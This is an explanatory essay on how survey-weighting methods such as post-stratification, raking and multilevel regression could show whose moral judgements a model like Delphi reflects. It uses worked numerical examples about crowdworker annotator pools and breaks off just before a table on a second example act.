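# Survey weighting as a test of whose moral judgements a trained model reflects

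## Moral models and the people who label their data

Survey weighting is a set of statistical methods for estimating what a population thinks from a sample that doesn't match its make-up. If a poll reaches too many graduates, the pollster counts each graduate's answer a little less and everyone else's a little more. Machine learning has a similar problem with moral judgements. A moral-judgement model is a program that reads a description of an act ("helping a friend spread fake news") and returns a verdict ("it's bad"). It learns to do this from a large collection of verdicts from people, mostly paid workers on an online marketplace, who were not chosen to resemble the public.

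The *annotator pool* is the people whose judgements became a data set's labels. The *target population* is the group whose judgements researchers want to know, such as all adults in the United States. If weighting can turn a result about the pool into an estimate for the population, it can also help to show whose judgements a trained model reflects.

### How judgements become labels

Building a moral data set and training a model on it usually takes four steps. Someone writes or collects short descriptions of situations, annotators judge them, researchers combine each item's judgements into one label, and they train a model to predict it. The details of each step determine what a label means, and they vary more than the shared name "moral judgement" suggests.

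Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, started with 104,000 one-line situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a corpus of everyday stories. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people pick up small paid tasks, read a situation and wrote one to five "rules of thumb" that it brought to mind. They produced 292,000 rules, each joining an act to a verdict, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Another worker, or occasionally the same one, then separated the act from the verdict, placed the verdict on a five-step scale from very bad to very good, and answered further questions, such as whether the act is legal and how many people would probably agree.

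There is a catch in the five-step scale. Forbes and colleagues told workers to transcribe the verdict that the rule already contained, whether or not they shared it. A worker who thought the rule mistaken could show this only by giving a low estimate of how many people agree. So the moral opinion in the label belongs to whoever wrote the rule, and each rule has one writer. (Even transcription left room for disagreement. For the rule that you have to do whatever is necessary in an emergency, the public file contains readings from "bad" to "very good".)

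Other teams have several workers judge the same item, which is closer to a vote. In *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019), three workers read each of about 45,000 social media posts and marked whether it could offend anyone. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a data set named ETHICS. For its short everyday cases, workers wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Other workers then relabelled the scenarios, and the team discarded those with low agreement.

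Merging of this kind loses information that weighting needs. A majority vote gives the same label to a three-to-two split and a five-to-nothing split. Filtering for agreement loses more, because it removes the items on which people differ, where the make-up of the pool could have changed the answer. The filter made sense for Hendrycks and colleagues, who wanted clear-cut cases and steered workers away from topics like capital punishment. But an item can pass as "clear-cut" because the pool was uniform, when a broader public would have split.

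### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

The best-known model trained on such data is Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in 2021. *Can machines learn morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) described it in a preprint, and a later revision counted over four million queries to the public demonstration. The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Far more capable models now exist, but Delphi remains a useful example because its training data are unusually well documented.

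Those data are the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements. According to Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, they come from four existing data sets:

- Social Chemistry: 1.5 million
- Moral Stories, a corpus of short narratives with moral and immoral actions: 144,000
- Social Bias Frames: 28,000
- ETHICS, of which they used only the short everyday cases: 21,000

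The total is the number of training examples, and a single human judgement often produced several of them. From the rule that it is kind to protect the feelings of others, Jiang and colleagues made one statement for Delphi to accept and a reversed one, that it is rude to protect them, for Delphi to reject. They also used acts alone, acts with their situations, and questions built from either. About 478,000 examples require a yes or no to a moral statement, and about 1.2 million require an open-ended verdict on an act.

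Nearly nine in ten of the examples trace back to Social Chemistry, and 137 workers did all the work for it, averaging more than 2,000 rules each. Statistically, this is a survey of 137 people who gave a very large number of answers, and reversing or rephrasing those answers does not increase the number of people sampled.

The team built Delphi by taking Unicorn, a model based on Google's T5 language model that already answered common-sense questions, and training it further on the Norm Bank. Delphi handles context fairly well. It calls killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

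### What an accuracy of 92.8% measures

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time on examples it had not seen in training. The article's text presents this figure as agreement with held-out labels, but the caption to the main results describes a comparison by human evaluators on 1,000 test items. According to the methods section, three Mechanical Turk workers per item judged whether Delphi's answer was plausible, and the majority view counted. This test is easier to pass than agreement with labels, because a person can find a verdict plausible without sharing it. The team did not collect the evaluators' age or gender.

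For the question of whom Delphi resembles, it makes little difference which description is right. The labels and the evaluators both came from crowd work, and neither came from a sample of the US public. Three questions are easy to run together here:

- Do the labels match the population?
- Does the model match the labels?
- Does the model match the population?

Delphi's accuracy answers only the question about model and labels. Suppose, to keep things simple, that there are two possible verdicts, "wrong" and "not wrong", and that the population's verdict on an item is whatever most of its members think. Let *a* be the share of items on which the model matches the label, and *q* the share on which the label matches the population. The model then matches the population in two kinds of case: where both of these matches hold, and where both fail, so that the model's error cancels the label's.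 Provided that *a* + *q* is at least 1, the share of items on which model and population agree must lie between

*a* + *q* − 1 and 1 − |*a* − *q*|.

With *a* at 0.928 and a hypothetical *q* of 0.80, Delphi would agree with the public on between 72.8% and 87.2% of items. If *q* were 0.60, the range would be 52.8% to 67.2%. Delphi's test contains no information about *q*, and a larger test set of the same kind would only make the estimate of *a* more precise.

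Jiang and colleagues found that Delphi labels eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka as normal, although people there consider it unclean and offensive. Delphi's judgements could also differ from those of Americans whom the annotator pool under-represents, and the accuracy score would not reflect the difference.

The same reasoning applies to Delphi's competitors. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 79.5% on the Norm Bank without being given any examples. GPT-4 therefore predicted these crowdworkers' judgements less well than Delphi did, but it could in principle have been closer to the judgements of the American public, which this score doesn't measure.

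### Where current language models get their verdicts

Today's general-purpose language models, which have no Norm Bank, absorb moral attitudes from the text on which they first train (pretraining). Developers then adjust them with human feedback. Paid raters compare answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. Some developers also train the model to follow written principles. In the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues accept that learning from raw text gives models some moral sense, but they argue from the GPT results that this and general alignment training are not enough to predict people's judgements. The models behind those results are now several generations old.

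Nobody can list the annotator pool for a model trained on web pages, human ratings and written principles, because the pool would have to include everyone who produced them. There is then no single answer to how well the labels match the population, but researchers can still test how well the model matches it by putting the same items to the model and to people.

For *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues asked 11 language models in August 2024 how many people would agree with each of 400 Social Chemistry rules, and compared the replies with those of 100 annotators, group by group. Nine of the models came closest to annotators aged 18 to 29, and the other two to those in their thirties. The researchers conclude that the models lean towards younger and wealthier people. The evidence is more mixed for income than for age, since eight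 models were closest to annotators earning $75,000 to $100,000 but three were closest to those earning under $30,000. Some group would also come out closest even if the differences between groups were small. The annotators were crowdworkers, so the comparison cannot show where the models stand among Americans at large.

### Who the annotators were

Survey statisticians distinguish probability samples from opt-in samples. In a *probability sample*, every member of the population had a known, non-zero chance of selection, as when a statistics office draws addresses at random from a complete register. An *opt-in sample* consists of people who chose to take part. Crowdworkers are an opt-in sample because they signed up to the site and chose the task. Nobody knows what chance a given American had of being included, so any correction has to rely on whatever characteristics the researchers recorded.

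*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to accounting for who labels data, reports that over 60% of US annotators are women, while in most of the world crowdworkers are disproportionately male. Two of the Norm Bank's four sources describe their own workers in more detail. The figures below come from Forbes and colleagues and from Sap and colleagues, except for the political leanings of the Social Bias Frames workers, which come from *Everyone's Voice Matters* by Wan, Kim and Kang (2023).

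| | Social Chemistry (137 workers) | Social Bias Frames |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 55% women, 45% men | 55% women, 42% men, under 1% non-binary |
| Race or ethnicity | 89% white, 7% Black | 82% white, 4% Asian, 4% Hispanic, 4% Black |
| Age | 27% aged 21–29, 39% aged 30–39, 19% aged 40–49 | 36 ± 10 years |
| Education | 44% bachelor's degree, 36% some college or associate's degree | not given |
| Politics | only the voting record of the worker's state | 63% liberal, 20% conservative |
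| Residence | 94% had spent ten or more years in the US | US and Canada |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the ETHICS annotators as English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Jiang and colleagues had no direct access to any of the original annotator pools, so they could only repeat what the source papers reported about them, if anything. They say Delphi reflects "educated, white crowdworkers in the US".

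The pool has only 137 workers, so the 7% who are Black are about ten people. The three age bands in the table leave 15%, or about 20 people, to cover everyone over 49 or under 21. If those 20 are split by gender and education, some combinations will probably contain nobody. Forbes and colleagues also selected their workers in a way that no demographic table records. Each worker had to pass a paid qualifying quiz on the guidelines, then a trial stage in which the researchers checked every rule they wrote, and feedback continued after that. This is good practice for getting well-formed rules, but it means that the 137 are people with the patience and verbal ease to get through it, whatever their age or race.

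### Which of these data sets anyone could weight

The table describes each pool as a whole, and weighting needs more than that. Suppose 30 of 50 annotators call an act wrong, and 55% of the pool are women. Nothing in those two numbers reveals how many of the women called it wrong, so there is no way to work out what would happen if women made up 51%. To weight an item, an analyst needs:

- the separate judgements, before anyone merged them
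- an identifier for each annotator, so that a thousand answers from one person do not pass for answers from a thousand people
- that annotator's own characteristics, in categories that match those of a census or a large official survey

The population figures come from outside the data set, and how the weights follow from them is a matter for the next section.

An analyst would have to start with the Norm Bank's four sources rather than the Norm Bank itself. Researchers can request access to the Norm Bank through a form, but its compilers used other people's data and had no access to the annotators.

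Weighting could change little in ETHICS, because filtering for agreement has already removed most of the variation that weights could act on. Moral Stories has a similar limitation in the form that Delphi used, where each action has a single label, moral or immoral, with no distribution of opinion. For both datasets, an analyst would first have to find out whether the teams recorded individual annotators' demographics.

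Social Bias Frames is more promising. Sap and colleagues invited each worker to give coarse demographic details, and Wan, Kim and Kang share a processed version, *SBIC_Disagreement*, with the posts, the annotators' demographics and a label for disagreement. If it also included each annotator's own answer, an analyst could estimate how groups differ across the whole collection. Three answers per post are far too few to weight any single post. The labels also concern whether a post could offend anyone, which is a narrower question than whether an act is wrong.

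Most of the Norm Bank comes from Social Chemistry, whose public files list judgements separately, with a numeric code for each worker, but leave out the workers' demographics. Galarnyk and colleagues obtained these by writing to the dataset's creators. But most of the 292,000 rules have only one labeller, so reweighting can't change the result for those rules.

The exception is the set of 400 rules, about one in every 700, that Galarnyk and colleagues used and Forbes and colleagues gave to 50 workers each. With the demographics from the creators, this subset meets all the requirements on the list. If its annotators resemble the full pool, each rule has three or four Black annotators, which is few, but more than most moral data sets have. However, the five-step verdicts in this subset are only transcriptions of the rule, and the agreement question asks what portion of people *probably* agree.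 Weighted to the US population, the answers to that question would estimate how much agreement Americans expect from one another, not how many Americans think the act is wrong.

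## How survey weights are calculated

A survey weight is the number of times one person's answer counts in an average. In a raw average, everybody's weight is 1. Statisticians have several methods for choosing other weights, and the most useful for moral labels are post-stratification, raking, and multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP). These methods differ in how much the analyst has to know about the target population and how well they work when some kinds of annotator are scarce.

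Suppose 100 annotators judge whether it is wrong to skip a cousin's wedding to go on holiday. Eighty are under 45 and 20 are 45 or older, but each age group makes up half of the adult population. Twenty-four of the younger annotators (30%) and 14 of the older ones (70%) say it is wrong.

### Post-stratification

The raw label mean, the unweighted share of annotators who call the act wrong, is 38%. This is probably too low for the population, because the more forgiving age group makes up four fifths of the annotators but only half of the public.

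To correct for this, the analyst sorts the annotators into strata. A stratum (or cell) is a group defined by a combination of characteristics, such as women over 45 with a degree, though here age is the only characteristic. Everyone in a stratum gets the same weight:

weight = stratum's share of the target population ÷ stratum's share of the annotator pool

| Stratum | Annotators | Share of pool | Share of population | Weight | Call the act wrong |
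|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 80 | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 24 (30%) |
| 45 or older | 20 | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 14 (70%) |

The 24 younger annotators who call the act wrong now count as 24 × 0.625 = 15 people, and the 14 older ones count as 14 × 2.5 = 35. The weights of all 100 annotators add up to 100, so the post-stratified mean is (15 + 35) / 100 = 50%. The weighted vote is a tie, whereas a majority vote on the raw labels would have recorded the act as "not wrong".

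The "post" in post-stratification means that researchers sort people into groups after the answers have come in. In ordinary stratified sampling, they decide beforehand how many people to recruit from each group.

There is a shorter route to the same 50%, which is to average the strata's label means using the population shares: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 70%. Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, writes the general version as

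θ = Σ *N*ⱼθⱼ ÷ Σ *N*ⱼ,

where *N*ⱼ is the number of people in the population who belong to stratum *j*, and θⱼ is the label mean of that stratum. The number of annotators in each stratum doesn't appear in the formula. It affects how precise each θⱼ is, but a stratum with 20 annotators counts for as much as a stratum with 80 if the two are equally large in the population. (All this assumes that the annotators in a stratum judge as other people in that stratum would, which statisticians call exchangeability.)

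Gelman points out that a person's weight depends on the whole sample, even though data files list it in a column next to age and sex. In the week before the 1988 US presidential election, CBS ran seven polls with identical designs. The weighting factor for men relative to women varied between 1.10 and 1.27 because each poll happened to reach a different mix of respondents. The same applies to any moral data set in which different workers judge different items. Suppose each item has 100 annotators and half the target population is older. A 50-year-old who is one of 20 older annotators on one item and one of 40 on the next should have a weight of 2.5 on the first and 1.25 on the second.

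The population shares also need care because official sources disagree. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared a million fictional Korean profiles released by the chipmaker Nvidia with several official counts of Koreans by sex, age group and province. The profiles could misstate a subgroup's share by up to 1.81 percentage points when compared with the resident register for April 2026, but by only up to 0.56 points when compared with the 2024 census of Korean nationals. The register includes Koreans living abroad and the census does not, and the population had aged between the two dates. A target population such as "all adults in the country" therefore needs a date and a rule for who counts. Differences of a point or two are small next to the 30-point gap in the invented item, though, and rarely matter much with pools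 as lopsided as those of most moral data sets.

### The loss of precision

In the example, the 20 older annotators account for half of the post-stratified mean. If one of them had given the opposite answer, the estimate would have moved by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.625 points for a younger annotator. The raw mean would have moved by 1 point in either case. An estimate that depends heavily on a few people will vary more from one pool of annotators to another.

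Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted annotators that would give the same precision as the weighted pool. The usual formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

For the invented item, the weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to 80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5² = 31.25 + 125 = 156.25. The effective sample size is therefore 100² ÷ 156.25 = 64, so weighting has the same effect as losing 36 annotators. The ratio 100 ÷ 64, or about 1.56, is the *design effect*. *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter by Kalton, Brick and Lê in a United Nations handbook on household surveys, lists the same 1.56 for a population of two equal halves where one half is sampled at four times the rate of the other.

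A direct calculation confirms the 64. The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its chance variation between one sample and the next. For the post-stratified mean it is 5.7 percentage points:

√(0.5² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 80 + 0.5² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20) = 0.057

An unweighted pool of 32 younger and 32 older annotators would have the same standard error. With 50 of each, the standard error would be 4.6 points.

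The match is exact because the answers vary equally within the two strata (30% against 70% in one, 70% against 30% in the other). Kalton and colleagues warn against applying Kish's formula where such conditions are far from met. They also point out that it exaggerates the loss of precision when the weighting characteristic is closely related to the answers. In their extreme example, a survey weighted to the correct numbers of men and women is used to estimate the proportion of women. That estimate has no sampling error, yet the formula would still give a loss. The formula also exaggerates the loss for the invented item, though less severely. The weighted pool is as precise as a simple random sample of about 76 people, rather than the 64 given by the formula, because the split between young and old in a simple random sample would vary by chance.

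The loss grows quickly as the pool becomes more lopsided. When the population divides evenly into two strata, the effective sample size is 4*s*(1 − *s*) times the actual size, where *s* is the share of the pool in the first stratum. A pool with 60 younger annotators out of 100 has an effective size of 96, so correcting it loses little precision. With 95 younger annotators, the effective size is 19, and the five older ones each have a weight of 10.

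Whether weighting justifies the loss of precision depends on how much the strata disagree. In the invented item, weighting raises the standard error from 4.6 to 5.7 points but moves the estimate by 12 points, which is worthwhile if each stratum's sample mean is right for that stratum in the population. If 38% of each age group had called the act wrong, the weighted and raw means would have been the same, and weighting would have reduced precision without improving the estimate.

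If a few weights are very large, analysts often cap them, which is called *trimming*. Lowering the older annotators' weight from 2.5 to a cap of 2 raises the effective sample size from 64 to about 73. It also lowers the estimate from 50% to 47.8%, because the older stratum now supplies only 40 of the 90 remaining units of weight. Trimming therefore makes the estimate steadier but brings back part of the imbalance that the weights were there to remove. Kalton and colleagues mention another remedy, merging strata until none is tiny, which has a similar drawback because the merged groups can no longer have separate weights.

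No general rule limits how large a weight may be. Korean standards for election polls, according to Song and Hong, allow weighting ratios of 0.7 to 1.5 for sex, age group and region. Both weights in the invented item fall outside that range, so a Korean pollster with this sample would have to recruit more older people. Recruiting more people from underrepresented groups would often be better than weighting for a moral data set too, but annotation has usually finished years before anyone considers weighting the data.

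### Raking

Age is rarely the only imbalance. Suppose 60% of the 100 annotators have a degree, compared with 40% of the population, and the pool consists of 50 younger graduates, 30 younger non-graduates, 10 older graduates and 10 older non-graduates.

Post-stratifying on both characteristics requires the population share of each of the four combinations, called the *joint distribution*. Often the analyst has only the *margins*, meaning the shares for each characteristic separately, for example that half the population is under 45 and 40% has a degree. Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2021), who weighted Twitter users to resemble the residents of US counties, report in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* that researchers seldom have joint distributions for more than two or three variables. Even where the figures exist, each added characteristic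 multiplies the number of strata, which can come to exceed the number of annotators. Two age groups, two levels of education, two genders, four ethnic groups and four regions make 128 combinations, so a pool of 100 annotators must leave at least 28 of them empty. An empty stratum has no weight, because the formula would divide by zero.

Raking requires only the population margins, which are the distributions of each characteristic taken separately. The analyst adjusts the weights to match the population on one characteristic, then on the next, and repeats the cycle until every margin fits. Fienberg (1970), in *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables*, credits the procedure to Deming and Stephan's *On a Least Squares Adjustment of a Sampled Frequency Table* (1940) and proves that it converges. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) report in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples,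 What Matters Most?*, a Pew Research Center study, that raking is the most common way to weight opinion polls.

The first step for the invented item is to multiply the younger annotators by 0.625 and the older ones by 2.5, as before. This makes the age groups equal, but graduates now have a weighted total of 56.25 when they should have 40. The second step therefore multiplies every graduate by 40 ÷ 56.25 = 0.711 and every non-graduate by 60 ÷ 43.75 = 1.371. This corrects the education totals but makes the age groups unequal again, at 47.9 younger and 52.1 older. Repeating both steps removes most of that imbalance.

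| Weighted total | Younger graduates | Younger non-graduates | Older graduates | Older non-graduates | All under 45 | All graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 60 |
| Cycle 1, after age | 31.3 | 18.8 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50 | 56.3 |
| Cycle 1, after education | 22.2 | 25.7 | 17.8 | 34.3 | 47.9 | 40 |
| Cycle 2, after age | 23.2 | 26.8 | 17.1 | 32.9 | 50 | 40.3 |
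| Cycle 2, after education | 23.0 | 26.9 | 17.0 | 33.1 | 49.97 | 40 |
| At convergence | 23.0 | 27.0 | 17.0 | 33.0 | 50 | 40 |

Each annotator's weight is their group's final total divided by the number of annotators in that group: 0.46 for a younger graduate, 0.90 for a younger non-graduate, 1.70 for an older graduate and 3.30 for an older non-graduate. Correcting for a second characteristic reduces the effective sample size from 64 to about 58.

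Each of these weights is the product of one factor for age and one for education. In either age group, a non-graduate counts 1.95 times as much as a graduate. Raking therefore can't change how strongly age and education are associated in the pool. There are 5 graduates for every 3 non-graduates among the younger annotators and equal numbers among the older ones, so the odds of having a degree are 1.67 times as high for the younger group. Raking lowers the odds for both groups but leaves this ratio unchanged. The manual for the statistical software SAS, in its *General Statistics Examples*, describes this as preserving the interactions in the initial table.

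The population's ratio could be quite different, and it can't be calculated from the margins. If half the population is under 45 and 40% hold degrees, younger graduates could be anywhere from 0% to 40% of it. Raking gives 23% because it preserves the association between age and education among 100 people who happened to sign up for annotation work.

How much this matters depends on the pattern of opinion. Here are two ways in which the 24 younger and 14 older annotators who call the act wrong could divide by education:

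| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Younger graduates | 12 of 50 (24%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Younger non-graduates | 12 of 30 (40%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Older graduates | 6 of 10 (60%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Older non-graduates | 8 of 10 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Raked mean | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| Lowest and highest means that fit the margins | 52.0% to 53.6% | 44.0% to 60.0% |

The raked means are nearly identical, but the one for pattern A is much more reliable. In pattern A, people without degrees are more likely to call the act wrong by similar amounts in both age groups (16 and 20 points), so moving people between strata while keeping the margins fixed changes the estimate very little. In pattern B, education makes no difference among the young but a 40-point difference among the old. That estimate therefore depends heavily on how many older people have degrees, which the margins don't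 determine.

*Bounding MrP* (Marbach 2026) calculates ranges like those in the bottom row. Its method finds the smallest and largest estimates that any joint distribution fitting the known margins would produce. For Swiss referendums, the ranges were narrow enough to separate regions with high support for a proposal from regions with low support. An analyst of moral labels could run the same check before trusting a raked mean. A narrow range would rule out the unknown joint distribution as a source of error, but it would not make the labels more trustworthy.

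Song and Hong's Korean profiles show the gap on real census categories. Raking them to the April 2026 register cut the largest possible error in a subgroup's share from 1.81 percentage points to 0.73, while post-stratification on the full joint distribution eliminated the error. Post-stratification was possible because even the smallest of the 204 strata held 246 profiles, which no moral data set comes close to matching.

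As a middle course, pollsters can rake to tables of two characteristics at once. Mercer and colleagues did this for every pair of demographic variables in their study. This would amount to full post-stratification if the only variables were age and education, but with five variables it matches all the pairs and leaves combinations of three or more as they were in the sample.

### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

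Raking avoids the problem of sparse strata by matching the sample to population totals for each variable, rather than for each stratum. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) instead uses a statistical model to estimate the average judgement in every stratum, including those with few annotators or none. *Poststratification into Many Categories Using Hierarchical Logistic Regression* (Gelman and Little, 1997) introduced the method.

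To see what the model is for, suppose the 10 older graduates in pattern A are eight women, four of whom call the act wrong, and two men, both of whom call it wrong. Suppose also that older male graduates make up 8% of the population. Post-stratification would give each of the two men a weight of 4, and so count 8% of the population as unanimous based on two answers.

An MRP model for this item, with *older*, *graduate* and *man* each equal to 1 if the description fits and 0 if it doesn't, could look like this:

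Pr(annotator calls the act wrong) = logit⁻¹(β₀ + β₁ × older + β₂ × graduate + β₃ × man + α for the annotator's stratum)

α ~ normal(0, σ)

The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability. The β terms describe how much more or less likely people are, across all strata, to call the act wrong if they are older, have a degree or are men. Each stratum's α is the amount by which it departs from this overall pattern. The second line makes the model "multilevel" by treating these departures as draws from a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of σ. The fitting procedure estimates σ from all the strata together.

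The size of σ determines how much a stratum's own data affects its estimate. Kennedy and Gelman (2019), in *Know your population and know your model*, describe a range from σ = 0, where every stratum's estimate is exactly what the overall pattern predicts, to a σ so large that each stratum is estimated only from its own data, as in ordinary post-stratification. Values in between give *partial pooling*, where each estimate is a compromise between the stratum's own label mean and the overall pattern.

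The logistic model has no short formula for this compromise, but a simplified version on the percentage scale shows how it works:

estimate = λ × (stratum's label mean) + (1 − λ) × (prediction from the overall pattern)

λ = *n* ÷ (*n* + *v* ÷ σ²)

Here *n* is the number of annotators in the stratum and *v* is the variance of individual answers. Suppose the overall pattern predicts that 60% of older male graduates call the act wrong, so that *v* is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Suppose also that strata typically depart from the pattern by 20 percentage points, which makes σ² equal to 0.04. Then *v* ÷ σ² is 6, and with two annotators λ is 2 ÷ 8, or one quarter. The estimate is

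0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 60% = 70%.

Without the two men, the model would have estimated 60%. Their answers raise the estimate to 70%, which is still 30 points below the 100% that their answers alone would give. If six men had all called the act wrong, the estimate would have been 80%, and with 50 it would have been about 96%. The result also depends on how much strata typically depart from the pattern. If they typically departed by only 10 points, two unanimous men would raise the estimate to just 63%.

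After estimating every stratum, the analyst post-stratifies as before, multiplying each estimate by the stratum's share of the population and adding the results. Older male graduates now contribute 8% × 70% = 5.6 points to the population estimate, instead of the 8 points they would contribute without pooling. How the analyst treats two people's answers therefore changes the estimate by a considerable 2.4 points, and in a pool with dozens of such strata, these differences can be the main source of noise.

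The great advantage of MRP is that it can handle many characteristics at once. *Introduction to MRP*, an online tutorial, works through a US survey question on whether employers may refuse to cover abortion in their insurance plans. It combines state, age, gender, ethnicity and education into 12,000 strata and estimates opinion in all of them from 5,000 respondents, so most strata have no respondents. The model can also include facts about groups. The tutorial uses each state's region and its 2016 Republican vote share, which help to predict opinion in a state like Vermont from similar states.

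Pooling also prevents absurd estimates for small groups. In the tutorial's example, a survey reaches ten Hispanic respondents, none of whom supports the statement. A standard logistic regression with a separate coefficient for each ethnic group would estimate zero support among Hispanic people, with the group's coefficient going to minus infinity. The multilevel model lowers its estimate for the group but keeps it well above zero. An analyst using Social Chemistry would face much the same problem, because it has only about ten Black annotators.

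One drawback of MRP is that it requires a model for each outcome, whereas a single set of raked weights works for every question that the same people answered. Mercer and colleagues left MRP out of their comparison because it can be inefficient for polls on many topics. With the thousands of items in a moral data set, an analyst could instead fit one large model that also groups answers by item. The estimate for each item would then draw on answers to the others, just as the estimate for each stratum draws on data from other strata. This adds the assumption that people's answers to different moral questions follow related patterns.

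MRP also needs the joint distribution of all the characteristics in the model, because the last step weights each stratum by its population share. Where a census doesn't publish the full table, Marbach recommends raking a survey's table to the known margins. This assumes that the characteristics are associated with each other in the survey as they are in the population, so a national probability sample is much better than the annotator pool. Some of the characteristics most likely to matter for moral judgement are missing from the census. The tutorial's model omits religion, which its survey recorded, because the census data did not include it.

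The most serious drawback is dependence on the model. A poor model does little harm in a stratum with many annotators, where λ is close to 1 and the estimate comes mostly from their answers, but in a sparse stratum the estimate is mostly the model's prediction. If older male graduates really were unanimous about cousins' weddings, the model above would still have given 70%, and the two men's answers could not have revealed the error. A model that omits an important interaction, such as the one between age and education in pattern B, would make similar mistakes in many strata at once.

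Kennedy and Gelman recommend MRP for opt-in samples, including workers on Mechanical Turk, but they doubt that it would achieve much with a sample of around 50 people who each contribute to only one condition. Estimates for unobserved groups would be very noisy, or would depend strongly on the model's assumptions. An analyst who modelled together the 400 Social Chemistry rules that have 50 annotators each would have up to 20,000 judgements, but they would still come from roughly a hundred people. The number of people limits how well a model can learn the differences between strata.

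## What it means to separate annotator effects from general moral content

Weighting moved the label mean for the cousin's wedding from 38% to 50%. Both figures come entirely from annotators, in different proportions, so weighting does not split the result into the annotators' contribution (the 12-point difference) and the moral content of the item (the 50%). The 50% matches the population's view if annotators judge as other people of their age do, and even then it averages two age groups that disagree.

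### The gap between the pool and the population

Demographers had a similar problem with death rates. One town can have more deaths per thousand people than another because its residents are older, or because people of any given age are more likely to die there. Kitagawa (1955), in *Components of a Difference between Two Rates*, showed how to calculate how much of the gap comes from each source. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression version in 1973 to study differences in pay. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that Kitagawa's method is the special case in which the outcome is yes or no and the characteristics are categories. That case fits "wrong" or "not wrong" labels sorted into strata.

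For moral labels, the calculation needs four numbers for each stratum:

- *S*, its share of the annotator pool
- *P*, its share of the target population
- *m*, the label mean of its annotators
- *M*, the label mean that its whole membership would give

The gap between the pool and the population is then

raw label mean − population mean = Σ (*S* − *P*) × *m* + Σ *P* × (*m* − *M*).

The first sum is the composition effect, which comes from having strata in the wrong proportions. The second is within-stratum selection, which comes from annotators who differ from other people in their stratum. The equation holds without any assumptions because it only adds and subtracts the post-stratified mean, Σ *P* × *m*.

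Suppose that 35% of all younger people and 60% of all older people would call it wrong to skip the wedding.

| Stratum | *S* | *P* | *m* | *M* | (*S* − *P*) × *m* | *P* × (*m* − *M*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 30% | 35% | +9 | −2.5 |
| 45 or older | 0.2 | 0.5 | 70% | 60% | −21 | +5 |
| Total | | | | | −12 | +2.5 |

The population mean is 47.5%, so the raw mean of 38% is 9.5 points too low. Weighting removes the −12-point part of this error and leaves the +2.5-point part, so the post-stratified mean of 50% is 2.5 points too high.

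Weighting has helped here, but nobody could tell that from the labels, because the last column depends on *M*, which includes people who never labelled anything. If the true stratum means were 20% and 50% instead, the 100 labels and the composition effect would be exactly the same, but selection would be +15 points and the population mean 35%. The raw mean would then be only 3 points too high, and weighting would increase the error to 15 points. Researchers need judgements from people outside the pool, preferably a probability sample, to find out which case applies.

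Whether a difference counts as selection or composition also depends on what the researchers recorded. For example, the older annotators might be harsher than other older people only because more of them are religious. If the researchers recorded only age, this difference counts as selection. If they had also asked about religion and had population figures for it, it would count as composition, and weighting could remove it.

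A second version of the split multiplies the differences in shares by *M* and the differences in means by *S*. For the wedding, composition is then −7.5 points and selection is −2. The total is still −9.5, but selection has changed sign. (Oaxaca and Sierminska explain that Kitagawa averaged the two versions, which here would give −9.75 for composition and +0.25 for selection.) In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) checked how often this happens with real data by comparing the mortality of men and women in 139 subsets of an intensive-care dataset. At least one term changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a large pretrained model, although far fewer of these reversals were statistically significant. They recommend reporting both versions.

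The version in the table is more practical for annotators because its composition effect needs only the labels and a census, and its selection term is exactly the error that remains after post-stratification. Younger annotators are 5 points more lenient than their peers and older ones are 10 points harsher, so whether annotators are harsher overall depends on the weight given to each group. The +2.5 therefore shouldn't be read as evidence that annotators are harsher than their peers.

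### The parts of a single label

A model of moral judgement learns from thousands of items, and a pool can distort them all in the same way or each in a different way. To tell these apart, statisticians use a mixed model, a regression that estimates effects of groups alongside effects of individual people and items. It treats each label as a sum:

label = overall mean + item + group + item-by-group + individual annotator + error

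The item effect is how much more or less condemnation an act gets than the average act. The group effect is how much harsher or more lenient a group is across all the acts, and the item-by-group effect is how far the group departs from that tendency on a particular act. The annotator effect is a person's baseline, which *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of how people label hateful language, calls a "starting point". Everything else, such as a lapse of attention, is error.

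Suppose the annotators also judge whether it is wrong to read a partner's messages without asking. The table gives two possible results for this act, with the wedding for comparison.

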